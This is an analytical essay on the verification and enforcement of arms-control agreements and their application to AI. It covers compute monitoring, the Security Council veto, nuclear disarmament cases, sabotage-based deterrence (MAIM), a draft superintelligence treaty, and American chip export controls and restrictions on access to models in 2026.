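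Careful design can reduce the trade-off between verification and secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States proposed verifying a ban on intermediate-range missiles by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. American officials later realised that they could not accept this themselves, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and industrial processes. For the 1987 treaty they devised a sensor, placed at the exit of a missile factory, that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

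Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off may not have caused all of that spending, since the same rivals had other reasons to arm. Coe and Vaynman may be too optimistic about what inspectors can achieve with enough access. They cite British and French officials who believed that the Allied inspections of Germany after the First World War had worked. But in an appendix to a later article, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe describe how hard it was for those inspectors to sort military from civilian machinery in some 7,000 factories. One firm, Rhein-Metall, made artillery under cover of railway work.

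### Telling military from civilian uses

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) explains why some dual-use technologies are easier to control than others. Two properties matter most. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look alike, come from the same production lines and appear in the same places, and on how fast an owner can convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, a state needs closer inspection to be sure that its rival is complying.

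The other property, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. An inspector who visits a uranium enrichment plant learns little about the country's tanks, but one who visits a drone factory may learn about many other weapons and products. High integration therefore makes inspection more dangerous to the inspected state. Vaynman and Volpe took the idea from the economics of general-purpose technologies, so any such technology is highly integrated almost by definition.

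Vaynman and Volpe applied the two measures to 24 weapons technologies and the agreements that states made or tried to make about them. Five of the technologies changed category over time, so there are 29 cases. The table places four of them in the grid formed by the two measures, along with AI, which Vaynman and Volpe discuss only in their conclusion.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since 1970: several treaties, with varied forms of verification | Warships: treaties that each side checked with its own intelligence |
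| Military use hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: a treaty with intrusive inspections | Biotechnology since 1953: a ban without inspections. AI: no agreement |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right corner the "dead zone". It contains five of their cases: biotechnology, cyberweapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006 and space technology since 1970. Only biotechnology has an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. States reached some agreement in 21 of the other 24 cases, though in three of the 21 the victors in a war imposed it on the losers.

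Satellites show how a weapons ban can become harder to verify as a technology develops. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from one carrying a bomb, and the Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspection. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armies and businesses both relied on satellites. The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that cooperative verification measures could reveal too much information.

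Missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets. A proposed missile freeze failed in the mid-1960s, when the Soviet Union used the same boosters and facilities to launch spacecraft and test missiles. By the early 1970s, space rockets were larger and stood at well-known launch sites, while missiles sat in underground silos, and the first limits on missiles needed no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman had credited this success to better satellite surveillance. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on the change in the rockets. An American intelligence estimate from 1962 supports them, because analysts had already found the main Soviet space facilities but could not separate the civilian programme from the military one.

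Five cases are few, and the scholars who proposed the theory also did the coding. A more serious problem is that widely used technologies are usually also valuable. Governments may have left drones and cyberweapons uncontrolled because they wanted them, and may have done so even if inspection had been easy. To guard against one version of this problem, Vaynman and Volpe left semiconductors and high-performance computers out of the data. Their appendix rates both as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, but states had seen little benefit in limiting them, and including them would have made the theory look stronger than it is. Politics can also change while a technology stays the same. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman argues in her 2026 book that uncertainty after a change of leadership or social unrest can make arms control possible between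 enemies.

Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control AI to face insurmountable obstacles, because military AI will look like civilian AI and both will be everywhere. This is a strong argument against a treaty that bans military uses and permits civilian ones, but a weaker one against a cap on the size of training runs, since an inspector can measure a run's size without knowing its purpose. Such a cap would make AI more like warships, for which detection is manageable and the main difficulty is what else inspectors might learn.

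### What monitoring of AI training could show

A large training run is hard to conceal completely because it needs thousands of advanced chips, fast connections between them, and a great deal of electricity and cooling. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any run above a set amount of computing. Laboratories and data-centre operators would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly governed secretariat would compare these with chip inventories and ask for access if the two did not match. Each side could keep developing AI but would have warning of what the other was doing. Daley thinks both might want this if neither expects a small lead to last.

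Engineers have proposed ways to make the records trustworthy. Yonadav Shavit, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), suggests that chips should store occasional fingerprints of the model they are training. Inspectors would later check a random sample of chips against the developer's account of its runs. The sample could be small. If a country has used 1,000 of its 100,000 declared chips for a forbidden run, a random check of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 1,000. It cannot find chips that the country never declared, so inspectors would also have to track chips from the factory. Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), combine security features in the chips with separate monitoring devices and reports from staff, including whistle-blowers. Much of this equipment does not exist yet, and nobody knows how well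 it would withstand a determined government.

The information needed for verification would also be useful to a spy. Daley points out that one cluster may serve researchers, commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the army. A monitor who checks its chips, connections and network traffic could learn how fast the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work. Even a series of totals might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite images and electricity records. The inspected state must also worry about what its rival's future AI systems could infer from data stored today.

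Better analytical tools make monitoring both more effective and more threatening to the inspected state. If fear of spying leads a state to release less data, its rival becomes less certain of compliance and asks for more access, which increases the fear. Daley proposes "filterability", a system that keeps evidence of compliance technically separate from all other information and lets the inspected state check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Cryptography can help by letting an owner prove a statement about a computation without revealing the computation. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of information unrelated to compliance in six limited verification tasks, but Daley considers the method unproven for a whole treaty and a hostile state.

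### Why compute is a weakening measure

Even an exact count of computing power would be an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Daley distinguishes several ways round a limit, which pose different problems. A hidden cluster has to be detected, and if a run is spread over several firms or countries, someone has to add up the parts. Better algorithms involve no concealment, since a developer who needs less computing can obey the limit and still build what it was meant to prevent. If the computing needed for a given capability halved every year, then after three years a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 8 × 10^24 today.

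The computing a model uses after training is even harder to police. Reasoning models do better on difficult problems when they can work on them for longer. A developer could train a model within the limit and then give it a hundred times as much computing for each question, so that it can try many solutions and keep the best. Inspectors who monitored only training would miss this. To catch it, they would have to monitor how data centres serve their users, which would expose far more private and secret work than counting large training runs. Daley still defends training compute as a near-term measure, because a large run is visible and can be detected before the model is finished. He regards it as an indicator that negotiators will have to keep revising.

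No verification measure will remove all doubt, so governments have to decide how much they can accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and how many inspections were enough was a question of judgment that better instruments could not settle. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. Opponents of an agreement could exploit a dispute over how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to find in the same way, by treating every imaginable evasion as proof that verification had failed.

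### Who gains from weak verification

In the first numerical example of compliance, a state gained 10 by cheating and risked losing 22, so it would comply only if its chance of being caught was at least 45%. Suppose a great power's satellites, spies and intercepted messages give it a 60% chance of catching that state, while a small neighbour's own sources give it 10%. The state would keep a promise to the great power but break the same promise to its neighbour. If all three belong to one treaty, the neighbour is protected only as long as the great power watches and shares what it finds.

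Coe and Vaynman's model leads to the same conclusion. States can make an agreement without inspections only if their own intelligence is good enough, and for most of the Cold War only two countries could photograph each other's missile silos from space. Where nobody has good intelligence, detection depends on luck. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that defectors exposed the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, which the Biological Weapons Convention had no means of detecting. The United States later rejected a proposed verification system for the convention, partly to protect commercial secrets. Because of its large biotechnology industry, it had more to lose from inspections than most countries, and it also had better means of monitoring others without them.

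Even good intelligence can be wrong, so a state that monopolises the evidence can mislead others by mistake as well as by lying. In 2002, American agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing forbidden weapons, mostly because it had hidden them before. Governments without comparable sources had little basis for checking the claim, although inspectors returned to Iraq before the invasion and found no stockpiles.

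Weak verification can also help weaker states, because it makes their cheating harder to detect. Secrecy helps as much as strength, since a government can hide more if it controls the press and owns the relevant factories. How much weaker states can gain depends on the technology. A small laboratory might conceal work on a pathogen, but a secret training run large enough to matter needs thousands of scarce chips, which few countries have. Weak verification of a cap on AI training would therefore mostly benefit states that already have a lot of computing power, especially secretive ones. The leading states would also have the best AI for analysing other countries' data and concealing their own activities.

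### A shared inspectorate

An international inspectorate could reduce this inequality by giving every member the same findings. It could also ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off if inspectors saw everything they needed but told other governments only whether a state had complied. The IAEA does something close to this for nuclear material. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. But they also saw that inspections could convince Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, giving the Soviets less reason to attack. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the risk to secrets was tolerable because nuclear plants are isolated from most other military activity.

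A shared inspectorate works only if states trust it, and Iraq had good reason not to trust the United Nations teams that the CIA had penetrated. Inspectors' nationalities and past employers can also weaken that trust, and many of the people qualified to inspect a frontier AI data centre would probably come from the American or Chinese companies that build them. It would help to rotate mixed teams and to let the inspected state examine their equipment and, as Daley proposes, audit what they take away. An intelligence agency could still combine the published findings with its own secret information.

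Who controls the inspectorate also matters. Wasil and colleagues note that 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, while the agency's General Conference, which includes every member state, elects the other 22. An AI inspectorate might need a similar arrangement to get the leading states to join, but if only those states ran it, everyone else would still depend on them. A purely bilateral system is fragile. When Russia halted American inspections under New START in August 2022, no third party had the right to continue them.

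Joint technical work can start before governments agree on a treaty. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and negotiators then built these methods into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley wants shorter, repeated trials for AI, in which governments, chip makers and independent scientists measure what a monitoring system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. If scientists from countries without frontier models took part, those countries could better judge a later accusation for themselves. They would still depend on others for any response, since even the IAEA can only report a violation to its board, which may refer it to the UN Security Council.

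## Enforcement by the strongest states

Punishing a detected violation takes economic weight or military force, so the states with the most of both decide whom to punish, and others can do little to punish them. In the compliance condition, g ≤ p(b + s), s, the punishment, is close to zero for the strongest states, so self-interest leads them to comply only if g ≤ pb. Their s is seldom exactly zero. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about 300 billion dollars of the Russian central bank's reserves, but they would not fight a nuclear power, and the war continued.

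### The Security Council veto

Serious violations of the main arms-control treaties go to the UN Security Council. The IAEA's board reports non-compliance to it, any party to the Biological Weapons Convention may complain to it, and grave cases under the Chemical Weapons Convention go to both the Council and the General Assembly. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise war. Either decision needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France, the same five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons.

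The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. A permanent member can therefore veto sanctions or force against itself. On 25 February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution deploring the invasion of Ukraine it had launched the day before.

Permanent members of the UN Security Council also protect friendly states. Russia and China vetoed new sanctions on North Korea in May 2022. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the existing sanctions. According to American and South Korean officials, Russia was receiving North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine at the time. Chatham House reports that Russia pushed to delete a passage on North Korea's weapons programme at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States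 has often used its veto to protect Israel.

Let q be the chance that a punishment gets past the veto. The condition becomes

g ≤ p(b + qs).

With the earlier numbers (g = 10, p = 0.5, b = 6, s = 16), a state complies only if q is at least 0.875. If its patron would block punishment one time in five, q is 0.8 and the state cheats.

The founders of the UN gave the great powers a veto because they thought the Security Council could not coerce a great power without starting a world war, and because the great powers would not have joined otherwise. Abolishing the veto would not make Russia or the United States any easier to punish. It would make more difference to weaker states with a powerful protector, which other countries could punish if the Council authorised it.

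### Five states, and what followed

Governments deciding whether to obey a non-proliferation rule look at what happened to others who did or did not.

| State | What it had | What it did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Six bombs under its own control | Dismantled them, joined the treaty in 1991 | No attack |
| Ukraine | About 1,900 strategic warheads, with launch control in Moscow | Sent them all to Russia by 1996 | Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded in 2022 |
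| Libya | Enrichment equipment, much of it still in crates | Gave it up from December 2003 | Sanctions ended; NATO bombed in 2011 and rebels killed the ruler |
| North Korea | A plutonium programme | Left the treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 | Heavy sanctions, no invasion |
| Iran | Enrichment plants, no bomb | Accepted limits in 2015, exceeded them from 2019 | Israel and the United States attacked in 2025 and 2026 |

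Iran is the least clear-cut case. It had hidden nuclear sites from inspectors in the past, but the IAEA reported that it was keeping to the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal when the United States withdrew in 2018. No other party could penalise the United States for leaving. Iran then broke the limits and began enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. The IAEA's board declared it in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025. Israel, which has nuclear weapons, attacked Iran the next day, and American bombers followed nine days later. Both countries attacked again on 28 February 2026, killing the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei.

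The strikes did a lot of damage to the part of Iran's nuclear programme that inspectors could see, but made anything that survived harder to detect. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that the IAEA's director told the Security Council in October 2026 that his agency had seen no attempt to repair the plants. But the agency no longer knows what became of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Iran refuses to admit inspectors to the bombed sites until the war is over for good, and a deputy foreign minister suggested that the inspectors probably wanted to find out how well the American weapons had worked. According to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*, the agency has never inspected another enrichment plant at Isfahan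 and does not know exactly where it is.

### Whether weapons protect better than compliance

Many people conclude from these cases that a state is safer with nuclear weapons than with a record of obeying the rules. North Korea's government said so in 2011, when it described Libya's disarmament as a trick to make the country easier to attack. *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Khatiri, 2026) reports that Iran's hardline Paydari Front called for withdrawal that October, arguing that the recent wars had proved the need for a deterrent. *Iran's NPT exit debate* (Press TV, 2026), on Iranian state television's website, argues more mildly that the attacks exposed the failure of international safeguards.

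The compliance condition assumes that a state which obeys will be left alone. Suppose that it instead faces a chance r of suffering the same punishment anyway, and that a state which finishes its weapon unnoticed is safe. Obedience then costs rs on average, and the condition becomes

g ≤ p(b + s) − rs.

With the same numbers, the right-hand side is 11 − 16r, so the state stops complying once r exceeds 1/16. A threat deters only if the state making it can also be trusted to hold back when the other state complies. A very strong state has a harder time earning that trust because nobody can make it keep its word.

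The historical evidence only weakly supports the claim that states which give up nuclear weapons get attacked. South Africa gave up finished bombs, Kazakhstan and Belarus returned their Soviet warheads, and Brazil, Argentina, Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan abandoned their nuclear weapons programmes. None of them has been invaded since. Most had no powerful enemy bent on attacking them, or had American protection. Taiwan does have such an enemy, so its outcome is still uncertain. Whether a state is attacked seems to depend at least as much on its enemies as on whether it disarmed.

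Ukraine possessed its warheads, but Moscow held the codes and controlled the chain of command. Much of the arsenal consisted of long-range missiles meant for targets in the United States. Ukrainian engineers had designed some of those missiles and might in time have replaced the controls, but until then Ukraine would have faced Russian pressure and Western isolation with a collapsing economy. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep the weapons anyway, because Russia might one day attack. He was right about the danger, but it is much less certain that Ukraine could have turned the arsenal into a working deterrent before Russia or the United States stopped it.

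Ukraine received only weak assurances in exchange for giving up the nuclear weapons on its territory. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders, and to seek help for it from the Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons. Russia later attacked Ukraine, and could use its veto to block action by the Council.

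NATO intervened in Libya in 2011 because Muammar Gaddafi was crushing an uprising, and it had a mandate from the UN Security Council. The crated nuclear equipment that Libya gave up could not have deterred it. To have a bomb by then, Libya would have had to finish a programme that was far from complete in 2003, while foreign intelligence agencies watched. But other rulers did learn from Gaddafi's fate that giving up a programme brings no lasting protection.

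Trying to get a nuclear weapon can be more dangerous for a state than having one or not wanting one. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, before either country had a weapon. North Korea got through this stage partly because its artillery could shell Seoul, which helped dissuade the Clinton administration from bombing its reactor in 1994. Iran had missiles and allied militias, but they did not prevent the attacks on it.

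The lesson is half right, because a finished arsenal probably does protect a government from invasion, but most states would not necessarily be safer if they tried to build one. Even the protection has limits, since Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, when Israel almost certainly had the bomb. Iranian politicians disagree about whether trying would make Iran safer. Khatiri quotes a member of the Iranian parliament's security committee who fears that leaving the treaty would unite other countries against Iran. By 23 November 2026, bills to withdraw were before parliament, according to the Russian magazine Profile, although the foreign minister had reaffirmed Iran's membership at the start of the month. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that the IAEA had voted in September to send Iran's case to the Security Council, where Russia and China could veto any new sanctions.

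### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states enforce limits on AI by sabotaging any rival's bid for superintelligence, without a court or council. They would begin with covert interference and could move on to open cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centres, then wider hostilities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, and expect fear of sabotage to deter such bids.

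Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) against its critics. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could destroy its rivals' nuclear deterrents, so those rivals would not wait to see whether it kept a promise to behave well. They think the most dangerous moment would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on their successors. Frontier data centres are easy targets because their size and heat make them hard to bury, and most laboratories are badly protected against spies. On this view, the threat of sabotage will exist with or without MAIM, which only makes it more predictable through agreed warnings, inspections and a ladder of escalation. MAIM is meant to hold for some years, until states can agree on verified limits.

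Hendrycks and Khoja quote RAND researchers' objection that threatening to sabotage another country's AI is "unilateral and coercive". They reply that seeking total dominance through AI is the aggression, and that sabotage is self-defence. This is persuasive if the AI project would give its owner power over everyone, but the country threatening sabotage makes that judgement itself.

Another objection is that a state whose project is sabotaged loses little more than it would by stopping voluntarily. Suppose that superintelligence is worth 100 to a government, the project costs 10, and sabotage destroys it with probability d. The government goes ahead if (1 − d) × 100 exceeds 10, so sabotage has to succeed more than 90% of the time to deter it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives reasons to doubt that it could. Developers can restart a training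 run from a saved copy, and Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In war games described in the essay, the United States and China sabotaged each other constantly, but both kept developing AI, only more slowly. To do more than delay a rival, a state would have to threaten things besides AI, which makes a wider war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protection, which would reveal its intentions.

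The critics also question how a government would know when to strike. MIRI notes that AI takes over research gradually, so there is no clear moment when a rival crosses the line. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), imagines American officials seeing China stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistaking this for a race to superintelligence. They might also miss a new algorithm, just as the Chinese company DeepSeek's success surprised American policymakers in January 2025. A government that fears being struck first has a reason not to wait for better evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race itself, and that keeping the line deliberately vague can also deter rivals.

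Few states could take part in MAIM. The United States and China could seriously harm each other with cyberattacks, and perhaps Russia could too, but a missile strike on a nuclear power's data centre would risk nuclear war. The most severe steps, such as missile strikes, are therefore mostly usable against countries without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to the "ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts", in which the target could not strike back on nearly equal terms. Countries such as Brazil and Indonesia could have their own projects sabotaged but could not sabotage an American project, even if it threatened them.

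### Protective actions in the draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the same institute, sets written rules for the use of force. A party that suspects another of a violation must first ask for an explanation, which is due within five days. If the treaty's governing council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. Article XII also allows any party with credible evidence to take "protective actions" against any country, whether or not it has joined. These include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes.

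The draft allows force only as a last resort. The force must be proportionate, and the attacker must publish its aims and stop once the danger is over. It may not annex territory or use the treaty as an excuse for regime change. The council reviews each action only afterwards. The other parties promise not to retaliate for an action that meets these conditions. Scher and colleagues think that states would use force against a superintelligence project anyway, and that an explicit rule deters better than an unspoken one and leaves less room for abuse. Their limits on chips and training runs also answer part of MIRI's criticism of MAIM, because inspectors can measure both and the limits apply well before a machine can do its own research.

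The draft gives every party the same right to strike, but only the United States, China and a few others would have the means to use it. The United States and China would be the first members of the council, and because a surprise inspection needs the council's consensus, either could refuse one on its own soil. Each could still watch the other through its own intelligence service and its full access to the treaty's data. A small country bombed by mistake could appeal only to the council, and its attacker might be a member.

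A state that leaves the treaty must give twelve months' notice, surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and remain open to attack if it later pursues superintelligence. Scher and colleagues wrote this clause with North Korea in mind. It would work on a country that others could already coerce. If the United States or China left, the remaining parties would have the same legal right to attack but could not do so safely.

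The legal basis is also disputed. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Many lawyers accept force against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer accept it against a weapon or computer program that someone may finish next year.

### Penalties that the strong cannot block

One way to restrain the strongest states is to make the penalty automatic. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, if a party complained, the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could bring them back by vetoing that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025 and the sanctions returned in September, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. But the deal had no such penalty for the United States, which had already withdrawn.

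*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a mechanism that would punish the strong state. If credible evidence showed that the United States had broken a commitment, such as not to strike first, some of its own assets would automatically lock or self-destruct. One toy example is a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres. In the earlier example, the state that nobody could punish needed an s of at least 14 before it would comply, so the locked assets would have to be worth that much to it. The proposal is speculative. A government could try to fool the sensor that triggers the lock, or train new AI systems that have no lock, unless building them also triggered the existing one. Each side would also bargain for triggers it privately knew how to fool.

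Collective decisions without a veto have worked on a small scale. In 2017 Russian vetoes ended a joint inquiry by the UN and the OPCW into who was using chemical weapons in Syria. The next year the members of the OPCW, where no state has a veto, voted 82 to 24 to let its own inspectors identify those responsible. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty for chemical attacks on civilians. The United States had made a far more ambitious proposal in 1946, to remove the veto over punishments for nuclear violations, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Even where a majority can authorise a punishment, someone must be willing and able to carry it out.

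States can also arrange to stay vulnerable to each other. Scher and colleagues mention two ways to do this that they leave out of their draft. American and Chinese officials could have switches to shut down each other's chips, or chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Putting key data centres in third countries would let the hosts seize them. Such arrangements would give other states a way to hurt the strongest without going to war. They would also create a target for hackers and a means of blackmail, especially if any one country could switch off everyone's chips by refusing to renew the licences.

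RAND researchers disagree with Hendrycks and Khoja about how vulnerable AI projects should be. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting the projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient, and Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that partial protection could leave deterrence resting on missiles alone, if AI projects became secure against hackers and saboteurs but not against missiles.

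A country can improve its resilience without threatening anyone, but rich countries can afford to do more. Shared switches could help weaker countries only if some of them held one. If the United States and China held the only two, each could punish the other, and everyone else would still depend on their restraint.

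## Export controls and selective access to AI

Whoever holds a powerful technology can decide who else may have it. A government can do this through national law, and a company through its terms of sale, without any treaty. Outsiders usually have no say in either. With AI, a government or company can withhold chips, a model's trained parameters (its weights), or use of the model over the internet.

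| Thing withheld | Who decides | How a refusal takes effect | What the refused customer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Mainly the American government, through export licences | The seller may not ship them | The chips it already owns |
| Model weights | The developer, and increasingly its government | The developer does not hand them over | Any copy it has already downloaded |
| Use over the internet | The developer, its government or both | The developer blocks the account | Nothing |

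A country that uses an AI model online can lose access within hours, whereas one that relies on imported chips falls behind more slowly if supplies are cut off. The United States also claims authority over AI chips sold between foreign countries, because the Taiwanese factories that make them use American software and machinery.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

During the Cold War, armies and intelligence agencies were the main users of strong encryption, and the United States classified it as a munition. By the 1990s, banks, shops and web browsers needed it too. The American government usually let companies export mass-market products only if their secret keys were 40 bits or shorter. Netscape therefore made two versions of its browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else.

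Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, used some 250 idle workstations to test 100 billion keys an hour, and found the right one in three and a half hours. At that speed, trying every 128-bit key would take far longer than the age of the universe. American intelligence agencies could also break the 40-bit encryption sold to foreign customers.

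Yasmine Abdillahi, writing for the Atlantic Council in 2026, describes the result of the encryption controls as a two-tier world. Institutions outside the circle of trusted partners had worse tools, even if they were not enemies of the United States. She attributes the end of the controls to open-source alternatives, collective pressure from Europe and commercial demand. The mathematics was public, and PGP, a free encryption program, had been spreading across the internet since 1991. While American prosecutors were investigating its author, MIT Press printed the source code as a book, which anyone could legally send abroad. American software firms complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals. In January 2000 the government allowed exports of retail products with keys of any length to most countries. The European Union soon obtained even easier terms. African states also benefited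 from the changes, though they had not helped to bring them about.

The weakened products did damage long afterwards. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick many browsers and websites, including a US National Security Agency site, into falling back on the old export-grade encryption.

Controls on AI may last longer than those on encryption did. An encryption program is short and runs on any computer, so the restrictions became hard to enforce once someone published one. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, which few suppliers can provide. But once a developer has published a model's weights, they can spread as easily as the encryption program PGP did.

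### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended the controls to most of the world and sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unlimited |
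| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Brazil, Poland and Switzerland | About 50,000 H100 chips per country up to 2027, with extra allowances for approved data centres |
| 3 | China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo | Refusal in nearly all cases |

The rule split the European Union, placing 17 of its 27 members in the second tier. A second-tier government could double its country's allowance by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls. Approved American cloud companies could build data centres in second-tier countries, but they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one second-tier country. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted open-weight models. These provisions would have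 let Washington limit most other countries' share of the world's computing power and reward those that aligned with it.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The administration formally repealed it in November 2026, in the same document that set out new controls (Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026).

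### The chip rules now in force

The American government currently requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to about 45 countries, and to companies anywhere that are headquartered in China or another embargoed country. It relaxed the policy for China itself in January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials decide case by case whether to allow sales of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which they previously presumed they would refuse. They still presume refusal for more powerful chips.

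The conditions protect the American lead as well as American customers. A seller must show that exports to China will not delay any American order, and it may ship China no more than half as many chips of a given type as it ships to customers in the United States. The bureau says it wants to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. In November 2026 the United States moved to restrict this access. Anyone who sells advanced chips to a data centre, in any country, now needs a licence if the seller knows that the data centre will provide a Chinese company with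 more computing power than about 760 H100 chips. The computing power of linked sites is added together, so a Japanese operator that rented a Chinese customer 500 H100s at each of two linked sites would exceed the threshold. If a data centre will not identify its customers, the rule presumes the seller knows that it will provide a Chinese company with more than the threshold.

The same rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which every shipment needs a licence, because American officials think that chips sold there are unusually likely to end up in China. The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, gets a presumption of approval.

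Enforcement has been imperfect. Singh also reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. If he is right, the controls have made it harder for Chinese developers to get advanced chips but have not prevented it.

### Claude Mythos and the order of 12 June

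Controls on chips slow down the building of new models. In 2026 governments and companies also began to restrict who could use finished ones.

In early April Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. They were members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. By 2 June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was inviting about 150 more organisations to join.

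On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

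On 12 June, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, Americans included. The European Union had negotiated for weeks before being offered Mythos, and lost it only days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Techzine, citing Bloomberg, reported that some Glasswing organisations could still use the older Mythos Preview.

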